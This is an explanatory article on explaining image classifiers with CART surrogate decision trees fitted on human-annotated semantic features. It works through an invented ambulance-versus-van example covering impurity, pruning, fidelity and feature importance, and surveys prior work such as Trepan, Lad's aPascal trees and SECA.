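# Explaining an image classifier with a CART decision tree fitted on human-annotated semantic features

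## Image classifiers, annotated features and surrogate trees

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "dog", "motorbike" or "kitchen". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and give no reason for the class they return. One way to look for the reason uses only the network's outputs. People annotate a set of images with features that have everyday names (wheel, stripe, long hair), and the classifier assigns a class to each image. CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard algorithm from statistics, then builds a small tree of yes/no questions that predicts the classifier's outputs from the annotated features. A person reads the tree to learn which features the classifier seems to rely on.

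### From pixels to a class

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, represented as a grid of numbers, and assigns it a class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A neural network computes the function in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights fixed during training, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted class. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network with a widely used design, ResNet18, that produces 365 scores, one for each type of scene.

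Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but the numbers do not correspond to words. Shifting a photograph of a bicycle twenty pixels to the left changes thousands of input values, even though the bicycle is the same. A weight in an early layer usually affects the score of every class, so nobody can identify it as the weight for wheels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a radiologist who wants to know whether a network would still grade a knee as severely arthritic if the x-ray showed no bone spur. She cannot test this directly in a network that goes straight from pixels to a grade, because no single number in it stands for "bone spur".

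### Features that people can name

A semantic feature, also called an attribute or a concept, is a property of an image that a person can name and annotate. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) used parts ("has wheel"), shapes ("is cylindrical") and materials ("is furry"). They distinguished these from features that help a computer classify images but have no name, of the kind "dogs have it but sheep do not".

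Once annotators have answered the same questions about every image, the answers form a table with one row per image and one column per feature. The method adds a last column for the predicted class. An invented example with five images:

| Image | Wheel | Handlebars | Engine | Furry | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | motorbike |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | motorbike |
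| C | yes | no | yes | no | car |
| D | no | no | no | yes | dog |
| E | no | no | no | yes | cat |

The table deliberately has no column for what an image actually shows, so if image B showed a bicycle, the table would not record it. Images D and E have the same answers for all four features but different predicted classes, so no set of rules over these features can tell them apart. The classifier returned "dog" for one and "cat" for the other because of something the annotators did not record.

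### Three annotated collections

Annotation on this scale is expensive, and most work draws on a few public collections.

Farhadi and colleagues made aPascal by adding 64 attributes to the photographs in PASCAL VOC 2008, an existing benchmark with twenty object classes. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, annotated about 12,000 individual objects rather than whole images, so a photograph of a man beside a horse has two rows. Getting one row per image requires cropping out the objects or merging their rows. Two workers gave the same answer 84.1% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves at almost the same rate (84.3%). The list of attributes is also incomplete. Farhadi and colleagues note that a cat and a dog can match on all 64, as images D and E do above, and a simple statistical classifier working from the human annotations alone reached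 only 74% accuracy on the classes.

Caltech-UCSD Birds covers a narrower field in more detail. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) presents 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators labelled each photograph with 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups. Belly colour, for instance, is a group of fifteen attributes, one per colour. The raw labels are noisy, and many later studies use a version cleaned by Koh and colleagues, who took a majority vote within each species (if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label). They then dropped the attributes that held for too few species, which left 112.

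Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the cleaned labels with the original annotations and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Counting only the answers that annotators had marked as certain raised this to just 84%. Part of the mismatch arises because the cleaned labels record a species' leg colour even for photographs that hide the legs. For a tree meant to describe a classifier, a more serious problem is that all images of a species now have identical labels. Most species have about 60 photographs. If a classifier gets five of them wrong, a tree fitted on the cleaned labels cannot tell those five from the rest, so the errors are lost from the explanation. Caltech also warns on the collection's page that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet, on which many classifiers begin their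 training. A classifier is likely to make fewer mistakes on pictures it was trained on, so its accuracy on these photographs may overstate how well it handles new ones.

Broden is broader than either. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled it from five earlier collections for *Network Dissection*, to find out what single units inside a network respond to. It has 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and most of them apply to individual pixels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat, for example, is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The colour labels are not human annotations, because a program assigned them. The natural way to turn pixel labels into a yes/no column is to write "yes" if the label occurs anywhere in the image. This works for beds and skyscrapers but not for colours, since nearly all photographs contain a black pixel. Ramaswamy and colleagues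 used only the part of Broden that comes from ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs, and kept the objects and parts that occur in at least 150 of its training images. This gave them 112 attributes, coincidentally the same number as in the bird data.

### The tree and its target

A decision tree classifies an image through a series of questions, each about one feature. Starting at the top node, each answer sends the image left or right to another node until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class. The answers from the top node to a leaf form a path, which can be read as an if-then rule. For the table above, a tree could begin with "Handlebars?" and classify the image as "motorbike" if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the next question could be "Furry?". A no would then lead to "car", and a yes to either "dog" or "cat", whichever is more common among the images that reach that leaf.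 CART chooses the questions automatically, picking the one that best separates the classes at each node.

Ordinarily, a decision tree learns to predict the true class, so it describes how the classes themselves differ, such as what sets motorbikes apart from bicycles. A surrogate is a simple model that learns to reproduce the output of a complicated one, so a surrogate tree learns to predict the class that the complicated model predicted. This is a small change in practice. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, shows it in a few lines of code that train a network on the true labels, collect its predictions, and fit a tree to them.

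This small change defines the method. A tree fitted to the true classes in the example would need the question "Engine?" to separate the bicycle in image B from the motorbike in image A. The surrogate tree doesn't need that question, because the classifier returned "motorbike" for both. Its rule "handlebars, therefore motorbike" describes the classifier correctly, even though it is false of real vehicles. People often most want to find the classifier's errors, which a tree fitted to the true labels would hide.

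Because the tree is fitted to the classifier's predictions rather than the dataset's labels, any disagreement between the two counts as the tree's error. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a study of classifiers for networks of linked items, also fits its tree to predictions, so it counts disagreements against the rules, not the classifier. Fidelity, the share of images on which tree and classifier agree, therefore measures how well the tree reproduces the classifier's predictions, not how good the classifier is.

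### Where the method comes from

Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published CART in 1984 as a way to predict outcomes from data. The idea of fitting a tree to another model's predictions came later. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented Trepan, an algorithm that builds a tree from a neural network's predictions. They tested it on four datasets, including the voting records of members of Congress and the test results of heart patients. With at most fifteen splits each, Trepan's trees matched the networks' predictions on 86% to 96% of new cases.

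Lower down in a decision tree, fewer examples remain from which to choose the next question. In Trepan, Craven and Shavlik solved this by generating as many new cases as they needed, such as a heart patient with a given combination of test results, and running the network on them. They could do this because the tree and the network had the same inputs. The method doesn't work directly for a tree fitted on annotated images, because the classifier takes pixels and the tree takes annotations. To get the classifier's output for "furry, handlebars, no engine", someone must first find or produce a picture that fits that description.

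A tree grown on pixels would have the same input as the classifier, but each split would test the brightness of a single point. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) criticize earlier extracted models in general for keeping the original model's input format, which people find hard to understand. Annotated features are easier to understand, but a tree fitted on them may lack information the classifier had.

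Computer vision researchers originally developed semantic features so that a system could describe an object it could not identify ("furry, four legs") or recognise a new kind of animal from a description. Lecture slides from UT Austin (2016) trace these yes/no attributes to work by Ferrari and Zisserman in 2007, and the approach took hold around 2009 with aPascal and a similar project on animals. Lad (2014), in a course project at Virginia Tech, combined attributes with surrogate trees. He trained a classifier on aPascal photographs, recorded its predictions, and fitted decision trees to those predictions with the 64 attributes as inputs. His classifier was a support vector machine, a technique that neural networks soon replaced, but the method does not depend on the type of classifier.

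### One prediction or all of them

Saliency maps are the most familiar way to explain an image classifier. A saliency map is a heat map laid over a single picture, in which the brightest areas mattered most to the classifier's output. If the lower half of a motorbike lights up, the map doesn't show whether the wheel, its round shape, the shiny metal or the road underneath mattered, so the viewer has to name the feature. Kazhdan and colleagues also cite experiments in which small changes to the input disturbed such maps, and others in which the maps did not reliably help people understand a model or correct its mistakes.

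A saliency map is a local explanation, which explains one prediction. A global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour across all its inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that decides on loans. Income may determine the decision for one applicant regardless of her age, but income alone may explain the model as a whole poorly if its decisions for other people depend on combinations of features. A surrogate tree is meant to be a global explanation, although in practice "all inputs" means the annotated images and others like them.

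A decision tree can explain a single prediction instead of the whole classifier. *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* (2019) uses CART to build a separate tree for each image, such as one that a Google network classified as an African chameleon with 99% probability. Global explanations can also take forms other than a surrogate model. The method in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) finds the named parts that may be responsible for a network's decisions, but the same parts can apply to several classes, so they do not yield a prediction to compare with the network's.

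### Three views of what the tree reveals

Opinions differ on how well a surrogate tree with annotated features explains a classifier. Lad treats the tree as informative as it stands and reads its paths as the concepts the classifier has learned. The approach of Kazhdan and colleagues reflects the view that one must first find the features in the values the network's layers compute, and only then fit a tree to them. A third view is that a surrogate leaves out too much of what the classifier does to explain it. Ramaswamy and colleagues partly share this worry and doubt that nameable features alone can ever account for a complex model.

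## Fitting the tree and reading its splits

All three views concern a tree built in much the same way. People collect the classifier's predictions, join them to the annotations, grow a tree with CART, prune it to a readable size, and measure how often it agrees with the classifier on held-out images. Most of the disagreement is about how to interpret the tree, but some of it stems from choices made while building it.

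### Collecting the predictions

The images used to fit the tree should come from outside the classifier's training set. Large networks often classify almost every training image correctly, so a tree fitted to their predictions on those images would be almost the same as one fitted to the true labels. The code example in *ReasonX* uses the same rows to train the network and fit the tree, which is harmless when demonstrating a tool but not when auditing a classifier.

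Annotated images are often too scarce to set many aside. Cross-validation avoids the need to do so by dividing the images into equal parts and training the classifier once for each part, leaving that part out and then classifying it. Every image then has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. For his classifier of twenty categories, Lad left out one image at a time, which in principle means 2,700 rounds of training for 2,700 images. That is practical with a support vector machine but not with a large network. The tree also ends up describing many slightly different classifiers, none of them exactly the one that people will use. For a finished network, it is simpler to take annotated images from its test set, fit the tree on some of them and check it on the others.

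Image names then link each prediction to its annotations. The true label has to stay out of the feature columns. Otherwise CART would split on it first, because an accurate classifier's predictions mostly match it, and the tree would show only that the classifier is usually right.

### Growing the tree

CART starts with all the images at one node and looks for the yes/no question that best separates the predicted classes. It does the same for each of the two resulting groups, then for the groups within those, until a group is pure, too small to divide or at the maximum depth. To compare questions it needs a measure of how mixed a group is, usually the Gini impurity. If pₖ is the share of a node's images with predicted class k, the impurity is

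G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

A node whose images all have the same predicted class has G = 0, and a node divided equally between two classes has G = 0.5. Therneau and Atkinson (2019) interpret G as a probability in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, the guide to rpart, a free program that follows the CART book. If we pick an image from the node at random and guess its class by a random draw with the node's class shares, G is the probability that the guess is wrong.

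A good split produces two groups that are purer than the node they came from. Suppose a node holds n of the N images in the whole tree, and a split sends n₁ of them one way and n₂ the other, into groups with impurities G₁ and G₂. The impurity decrease is

Δ = (n/N) × [G − (n₁/n) × G₁ − (n₂/n) × G₂]

CART computes Δ for every feature and splits on the feature with the largest value. The factor n/N is the same for all features at a node, so it doesn't affect that choice, but it makes decreases from different parts of the tree comparable.

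Choosing the split that leaves the fewest errors can mean rejecting useful splits. Therneau and Atkinson give the example of a node in which 80% of the cases belong to one class. A split divides it into a large group made up entirely of that class and a group with 54% of it. The same class is the majority in both groups, so the number of errors stays the same, but Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to about 0.22. The difference matters for trees that separate one class from many others, because most of their nodes start out with a large majority of one class.

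CART chooses each split without considering later ones, and scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page for a popular Python implementation, warns that such a search does not guarantee the best tree. For example, suppose a classifier returned "ambulance" for vehicles with either a flashing light or a stripe but not both, and all four combinations were equally common. Neither feature alone would reduce the impurity, so CART would have no basis for choosing one. CART is also awkward for rules that count how many features are present. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan allows splits of the form "at least two of these three features", but CART needs five splits to express the same rule, and a reader may not recognise it in them.

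### An example with 200 images

Suppose a classifier labeled 100 photographs as ambulances and 100 as vans, and annotators recorded whether each vehicle has a flashing light and whether it has a stripe.

| Flashing light | Stripe | Images | Predicted ambulance | Predicted van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 73 | 65 | 8 |
| yes | no | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| no | yes | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| no | no | 83 | 4 | 79 |

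At the top node each class has half the images, so G = 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. Splitting on the light produces a group of 90 images (81 ambulance, 9 van) with impurity 0.18 and a group of 110 (19 ambulance, 91 van) with impurity 0.286. Their weighted average is 0.45 × 0.18 + 0.55 × 0.286 = 0.238, a decrease of 0.262. Splitting on the stripe produces two groups of 100, one with 80 ambulances and 20 vans and the other with 20 and 80. Both have impurity 0.32, a decrease of 0.18, so CART splits on the light because it reduces impurity more.

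Among the 110 images without a light, the stripe still helps. The images with a stripe are 15 ambulances and 12 vans (impurity 0.494), and those without one are 4 ambulances and 79 vans (0.092). The weighted average falls from 0.286 to 0.190. Since the node holds 110 of the 200 images, the decrease for the whole tree is 0.55 × 0.095 = 0.052. Among the 90 images with a light, a split on the stripe would reduce the impurity by less than 0.001, and "ambulance" would be the majority on both sides anyway, so that node stays a leaf. The tree has three paths:

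- If there is a light, ambulance (81 of 90 images).
- If there is no light but a stripe, ambulance (15 of 27).
- If there is neither, van (79 of 83).

The tree agrees with the classifier on 81 + 15 + 79 = 175 of the 200 images, or 87.5%. With the light split alone, it would agree on 172 (86%), and always guessing the same class would give 50%. These figures come from the same 200 images used to fit the tree, so agreement on new images would probably be lower.

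The stripe split adds only three agreements, but it shifts most of the disagreements from ambulance predictions to van predictions. With the light split alone, the tree reproduces 81 of the 100 ambulance predictions and 91 of the 100 van predictions. Adding the stripe split changes these counts to 96 and 79.

### Cutting the tree back

CART grows a tree that is deliberately too large and then removes the branches that contribute little. The criterion is

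Rα(T) = R(T) + α × |T|

Here R(T) is the share of images on which the tree T disagrees with the classifier, |T| is the number of leaves, and α is the penalty per leaf. For a given α, the best tree has the lowest R(T) + α|T|. In the example, R(T) is 0.125 with three leaves, 0.14 with two and 0.5 with one. The total is 0.125 + 3α with three leaves and 0.14 + 2α with two, so the stripe split is worth keeping as long as α is below 0.015. The light split is worth keeping as long as α is below 0.36.

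For larger trees, CART calculates a similar limit for every node t that has a branch Tₜ below it:

α(t) = [R(t) − R(Tₜ)] / (|Tₜ| − 1)

R(t) is the disagreement at that node if it became a leaf, and R(Tₜ) is the disagreement with the branch in place. CART removes the branch with the lowest limit, recalculates the others and repeats. This produces a series of smaller trees, each contained in the one before. Values of α are not interchangeable between programs. scikit-learn measures R(T) by the impurity of the leaves instead of the errors, which raises the limit for the stripe split to 0.052, the same as its impurity decrease. In rpart's scaling the limit is 0.03.

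Cross-validation can also be used to choose α. The classifier's predictions stay fixed, and only the tree is refitted, usually ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the images. Therneau and Atkinson observe that the estimated error often drops sharply as the tree grows, then levels off and slowly rises. Where the error is level, the exact position of the minimum is largely due to chance. They describe a common rule, which is to choose the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the minimum.

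An example in the CART book, a faulty digital display, shows why trees need pruning. Each of the display's seven segments is correct with probability 0.9, and seventeen lights around it go on and off at random. The largest tree grown on 200 readings identified 85% of them correctly, but it used several of the random lights, and its cross-validated accuracy was below 70%. After pruning to about ten splits, the tree used six of the seven real segments and none of the random lights, and its cross-validated accuracy was almost the same. A similar problem can arise with annotated images. Most of the 64 attributes in aPascal or the 112 in the cleaned bird data are probably irrelevant to any one class, and some will match the predictions by luck in a small group of images.

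A tree meant for people to read may need to be smaller than the one cross-validation selects. The scikit-learn documentation suggests starting with a maximum depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves, and a minimum of five images per leaf.

### Measuring the agreement

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on held-out test cases and reported accuracy, the match with the true class, separately. For one dataset, the task was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. The tree gave the correct answer for 87.6% of the test cases but the network's answer for only 85.7%, so its accuracy was slightly higher than its fidelity.

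*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) recommends always reporting an error measure with a surrogate tree, because little theory guarantees that the tree represents the model. It also suggests comparing the cross-validation error with the error on the images used for fitting. A large gap suggests that the tree depends heavily on the particular sample.

Even high fidelity shows only that the tree agrees with the classifier on the images that someone checked. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from agreement over the entire input space. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that a random forest, a model that combines many trees, can be converted into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. An image classifier can't be converted this way into a tree that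 uses only annotations, because two images can have identical annotations but different predicted classes.

The ambulance example shows this limit. Any rule based only on the light and the stripe must give the same prediction for every image in a row of the table, so it does best by choosing the majority in each row. That gives 65 + 16 + 15 + 79 = 175 agreements, the same number the tree achieves. A deeper tree, or a neural network trained on the same two columns, could not do better on these images. Only additional features could reduce the remaining 25 disagreements.

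Plain agreement is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose the classifier labels 50 of 1,000 images "motorbike", and a tree fitted to reproduce that decision gives the same label to 25 of those 50 and to 95 of the other 950. The tree agrees with the classifier on 88% of the images, but a tree with no splits, which never returns "motorbike", would agree on 95%. Lad therefore used balanced agreement, which averages the share of the classifier's positive images that the tree also marks as positive (here 50%) and the share of the classifier's negative images that the tree also marks as negative (90%). The average is 70%, compared with 50% for the tree with no splits.

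Lad's trees reached about 70% on this measure, averaged over the twenty aPascal categories, and he concluded that the rules could be trusted. But a tree with that score can be weak. In the motorbike example, the tree labels 120 images as motorbikes, and the classifier gives only 25 of them that label. Lad's trees may have been better than this, because many combinations of the two rates average 70%, but the average alone doesn't show that they were.

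### Reading the splits

The feature at the top of a tree is the one that best separates the predicted classes across all the images. The order of the splits comes from CART's search, so it is not evidence of the order in which the classifier processes the features. The ambulance tree splits first on the light and then, for images without one, on the stripe, but the classifier may process both features at once, or neither.

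A feature's position in the tree also depends on how common it is. If ten of the vehicles had a red cross and the classifier returned "ambulance" for all ten, a red cross would perfectly predict that output, but splitting on it would reduce the impurity by only 0.026, a tenth of the decrease from splitting on the light. A feature can determine the classifier's output for every image in which it occurs and still appear near the bottom of a tree or be pruned.

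A lower split applies only to the images that reach it. The ambulance tree splits on the stripe only for vehicles without a light, because the share of ambulance predictions varies much more with the stripe in that group. In the table, the share for vehicles without a light is 56% with a stripe and 5% without one. For vehicles with a light, it is 89% with a stripe and 94% without one. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* treats features directly above and below each other as candidates for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. The counts are consistent with an interaction, but they only describe how the predictions vary with the annotations, not what would happen if someone added a stripe to a vehicle.

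The class shares in a leaf matter as much as its label. Two of the three leaves are labelled "ambulance", but the classifier predicted "ambulance" for 90% of the images in one and 56% in the other. The number of images matters too. The rule "no light but a stripe, therefore ambulance" is based on 27 images, and if the classifier had returned "van" for two more of them, the leaf's label would be "van". If these 27 were a random sample of such photographs, the true share of ambulance predictions could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 74%. Such small groups are one reason why lower splits change so easily from sample to sample.

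Both answers on the path to "van" are no. The rule is accurate for 79 of 83 images, but it does not include any feature that a van has. The tree does not show whether the classifier responds to something nobody annotated, such as side windows or a sliding door, or returns "van" whenever the signs of an ambulance are missing. A "no" may also mean that the feature was out of sight or that an annotator overlooked it. A missing feature is more informative when it excludes a specific alternative. In Lad's rule "handlebars, no window, wheels imply motorbike", the missing window plausibly helps to exclude cars.

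People often condense a tree into one importance score per feature. The simplest score is the sum of the impurity decreases from all the splits on a feature, divided by the total for the tree. For the light this is 0.262 / (0.262 + 0.052), or about 0.83, and for the stripe it is about 0.17. These scores describe only the tree. They would add up to 1 even if the tree barely agreed with the classifier, so the light's score does not mean that the light accounts for 83% of the classifier's decisions.

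### Features that never appear

A feature can be missing from the tree even if the classifier uses it. Splitting on the stripe alone reduces the impurity by 0.18, but once CART has split on the light, splitting on the stripe reduces it by only 0.052, because most vehicles with a stripe also have a light. A feature that overlaps even more with the light can be left out of the tree altogether.

Suppose the annotators had also recorded a roof bar, the frame on which the light usually sits. Of the 90 vehicles with a light, 88 have a bar, and of the 110 without a light, 2 do. The classifier returned "ambulance" for 80 of the 90 vehicles with a bar and for 20 of the 110 without one. As a first split, the bar would reduce the impurity by 0.247, far more than the stripe and only slightly less than the light. CART therefore still splits on the light first. Among the images without a light, the bar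 would reduce the impurity by only 0.002, so CART splits them on the stripe. The tree is the same as before and does not include the bar. It would also be the same if the classifier responded to the bar and not to the light, in which case the light would be a proxy feature.

A feature can also be missing from the tree simply because it does not vary among the images. All ambulances and vans have wheels, so a column for wheels would contain 200 identical answers and could not divide the images. The classifier might still fail completely on a van whose wheels are out of view. The features a tree can reveal therefore depend on the choice of images.

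One remedy is to look at the splits that CART rejected. rpart lists the best of these at each node, four by default. In the example, the list for the top node would show the bar second, with 0.247 against 0.262 for the light, so a reader would know that the choice was close.

### CART's surrogate splits

rpart also lists what it calls surrogate splits, which have nothing to do with a surrogate tree apart from the name. A surrogate tree stands in for a classifier. A surrogate split stands in for another split of the same tree when an image has no value for the feature in question. If a photograph cuts off the roof of a vehicle, the annotators can't tell whether it has a flashing light, and the tree needs another way to send the image left or right.

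CART chooses as a substitute the feature that best reproduces the original split, ignoring the predicted classes. If the stripe replaced the light, 156 of the 200 images would go the same way as before (the 73 vehicles with both features and the 83 with neither). Sending every image to the larger group, the one without a light, would match the original split for 110. Therneau and Atkinson measure the improvement over that as (156 − 110) / (200 − 110) = 0.51. rpart ranks the possible substitutes, discards those that do no better than sending every image to the larger group, and tries the next one if an image also lacks a value for the best substitute.

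rpart's importance scores also count these substitutes. Each one gets part of the credit for the original split, in proportion to how well it reproduces the division. For the tree with only the light and the stripe, the stripe would get 0.51 × 0.262 on top of its own 0.052, making the scores about 0.58 for the light and 0.42 for the stripe, instead of 0.83 and 0.17. The tree and the images are the same in both cases, so an importance score means little without its definition.

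The credit is shared because a feature can be hidden by another that overlaps with it, as the roof bar is. Therneau and Atkinson analyse 146 patients with prostate cancer, whose tumours are graded in two ways. Their tree for predicting whether the disease will progress splits on the tumour grade but never on the Gleason grade. Yet the Gleason grade gave the second-best split at the top node, and with credit for substitution it receives 20 of 100 points of importance, a higher score than two of the features the tree uses.

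scikit-learn deals with missing values without any substitutes. For each split it tries sending all the images with missing values left, then right, and keeps whichever works better. It also considers separating the missing values from all the others. In a tree of this kind for bird photographs, a split on leg colour could therefore partly reflect whether the legs are visible at all.

### One tree or one for each class

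The ambulance example has two classes, but most classifiers have many more. A single tree needs at least one leaf per class, so it would need at least 200 leaves for the bird species and 365 for the scene network of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Lad considered even twenty categories too many for one tree, since it could become too deep to interpret. He instead fitted twenty one-versus-rest trees, one for each category, counting an image as positive if the classifier assigned it to that category and as negative otherwise.

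Each of these trees is short and addresses a clear question, but together they do not form one consistent model. Two trees may each assign the same image to their own class, or all twenty may assign it to "the rest". The comparison with "the rest" also affects which features appear. In a tree for motorbikes, a single split on handlebars excludes nearly everything except bicycles. If bicycles are a small share of the images, CART gains little by separating them, so the tree may never show how the classifier distinguishes a motorbike from a bicycle. A tree fitted only on the images that the classifier assigned to one of these two classes is better for finding that distinction.

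One-versus-rest trees also have imbalanced classes, since the positive class is usually small. The scikit-learn documentation recommends balancing the classes before fitting, preferably with weights that give each class the same total. With 50 motorbikes among 1,000 images, each motorbike then counts as much as nineteen other images. This stops the majority class from dominating the choice of splits, but it changes the meaning of the leaves. A leaf with 5 motorbikes and 20 other images has weighted counts of 95 and 20, so the tree labels it "motorbike" with a weighted share of 83%, although the classifier returned something else for 20 of the 25 images. Readers therefore also need the unweighted counts to see how often the classifier returned "motorbike" in a leaf.

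### Graded features and predicted probabilities

CART can also split on numerical features, by trying different thresholds and asking whether the value is at most the threshold. Annotations can supply such numbers, for example the share of annotators who saw a stripe, or the share of the image that a bed covers. Unlike a yes/no feature, the latter distinguishes a bed that fills the picture from one that is barely visible in a mirror. But a numerical feature allows many possible splits instead of one, so it is more likely to fit the predictions by chance. Its splits are also harder to interpret: "Does a bed cover at most 3.7% of the image?" is less clear than "Is there a bed?".

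How the tree splits a feature with several named values, such as colour, depends on the software. rpart can divide the values into two groups, for instance red, orange and yellow against all others. scikit-learn needs a separate yes/no column for each colour, so the same division takes three splits. Grouping takes a lot of computation if there are more than two predicted classes, because the program then has to try every possible division, and fifteen colours allow 16,383.

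The tree's target can also be graded, because most image classifiers turn their class scores into probabilities. A tree fitted on predicted classes treats an image with a probability of 0.51 for "ambulance" the same as one with 0.99. A regression tree predicts the probability itself. It uses the variance, the average squared distance from the node's mean, instead of the Gini impurity, and each leaf returns the mean of its images. If the target is simply 1 for ambulance and 0 for van, the variance is exactly half the Gini impurity, so CART chooses the same splits as before. The splits can differ only when the probabilities vary among images with the same predicted class.

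*Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* uses regression trees to explain single images, with patches of similar colour as features instead of annotations. Google's network gave one photograph of a room a probability of 0.48 for "table lamp" and 0.42 for "studio couch". The predicted class alone, "table lamp", would not show that the couch was a close second. The method built one tree for each class, and these estimated 0.43 for the lamp and 0.47 for the couch. Each estimate was within 0.05 of the network's value, but they reversed the network's ranking by putting the couch ahead of the lamp.

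*LIMEtree* (2020) says that explanations of single images usually fit a separate linear model for each of the two or three most probable classes, and proposes one surrogate for several classes instead. CART can do this with a regression tree that stores one mean per class in each leaf and chooses splits that reduce the average variance across the classes. All the classes then share the same paths, which makes the classes easier to compare, but a split that matters for only one class may not be chosen.

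When the target is a probability, fidelity is usually measured by R², the share of the variance in the classifier's output that the tree reproduces, instead of the share of matching classes. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a tree that always returns the overall mean. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) used R² to compare several kinds of surrogate for single predictions on five datasets. The scores of linear models and ordinary decision trees fell sharply as the network under study became more complex. The paper attributes the trees' failure to their rigid splits, which cannot follow smooth curves. That explanation does not apply to yes/no features, because a tree with enough leaves can represent any rule based on them. Here, a low R² means that the tree is too small, that it had too few images to find the right splits, or that the annotations leave out something the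 classifier responds to.

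## The view that a tree on human annotations shows what the classifier has learned

The simplest way to interpret a surrogate tree is to read its splits as a description of what the classifier has learned. If the tree for "motorbike" splits on handlebars and wheels, then on this view the classifier has learned that motorbikes have handlebars and wheels. Lad made a strong version of this claim, writing that with such a tree, the developers of a classifier know exactly what it has learned and what it is missing.

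### The case for taking the splits at face value

Annotations are already in words, so nobody has to guess what a split on a column headed "fin" is about. Methods that look for concepts automatically tend to leave the user to guess what each concept means. ACE, for example, cuts photographs into patches and groups those that a network treats as similar. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, ran ACE on a classifier of sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish). A group could contain grey water, a grey fin and a grey belly, and they couldn't tell whether it stood for the colour or for the shark's body.

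A tree can also represent combinations of features, because each path lists features that must be present or absent. *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020), the master's thesis behind that work, gives the example of a network that classifies pedestrians as male or female. Existing methods could test whether the network associates bags with women, but Soilis found none that could test whether it associates women with a white bag and long hair, or men with a white bag and no long hair.

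The method needs only the classifier's outputs. An auditor who cannot inspect a company's network can still send it annotated photographs, record the predicted classes and fit a tree, then reuse the annotations for a competitor's network.

Finally, an unexpected split can expose a bias that test accuracy does not. If most of the bottles in a collection are held in somebody's hand, the same will be true in the test photographs, and a classifier that responds to hands will score well. A split on "skin" might reveal this bias.

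### Lad's motorbikes and bottles

The bottle example comes from Lad, who split 5,400 aPascal images equally into training and test sets and trained a linear support vector machine, which classifies an image by a weighted sum of low-level measurements. He then fitted twenty trees to its predictions. The motorbike tree used handlebars and wheels, as one would hope, but the bottle tree used "skin". Lad's explanation was that most of the training images showed a person holding the bottle.

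If hands appear with most bottles, "skin" will help to predict the output of any classifier that recognises bottles well, even one that ignores hands. Finding "skin" in the tree is still useful, and it suggests testing the classifier on bottles without hands, such as bottles on a shelf.

Lad trusted the rules because the trees' balanced agreement averaged about 70%. Chance is 50%, so the trees were two fifths of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The invented motorbike tree showed that positive rules with such a score can be wrong most of the time. But a tree that reproduces 40% of the positive decisions and all the negative ones also averages 70%, and one could trust its positive rules because they are never wrong, although they miss most of the category. Lad reported only the average for each category and did not state whether he measured it on the training or the test images.

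In a second test, he scored each leaf based on how many of its training images the classifier had got right, then gave each test image the score of the leaf it landed in. When the test images had human annotations, ranking them by this score put correct predictions ahead of wrong ones almost perfectly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the annotations are a strong clue to the true class. If an image is annotated "furry" and the classifier returned "bottle", the prediction is almost certainly wrong, and we can tell that without knowing how the classifier works. When Lad replaced the human annotations with attributes predicted by a program, the score usually did worse than the support vector machine's own measure of confidence.

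Lad described the project on a single web page, without peer review. He states the method and the view behind it clearly but gives little evidence.

### SECA: annotating what the classifier highlights

Annotators who describe a whole object also record features that the classifier may ignore. Balayn and colleagues tried to leave these out with SECA (SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis), a framework that starts by computing a saliency map for each photograph with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad makes several copies of the photograph with random noise added, calculates how strongly each pixel affects the class score in each copy, and averages the results.

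People then draw boxes around the things in the highlighted areas and name each thing and its properties in single words, such as "hair", "long" and "black". A program corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings. Each group becomes a yes/no column, as does each pairing of a thing with a property, such as "long hair".

The columns therefore mean something different from those in aPascal. A "no" under "skin" means in aPascal that the annotators saw no skin on the object, but in SECA that nobody named skin in a highlighted area. If the maps are right, SECA's features should be closer to what the classifier uses. However, SmoothGrad needs the network's weights, so an auditor with access only to the outputs would need a different kind of map. Every new classifier also needs a new round of annotation.

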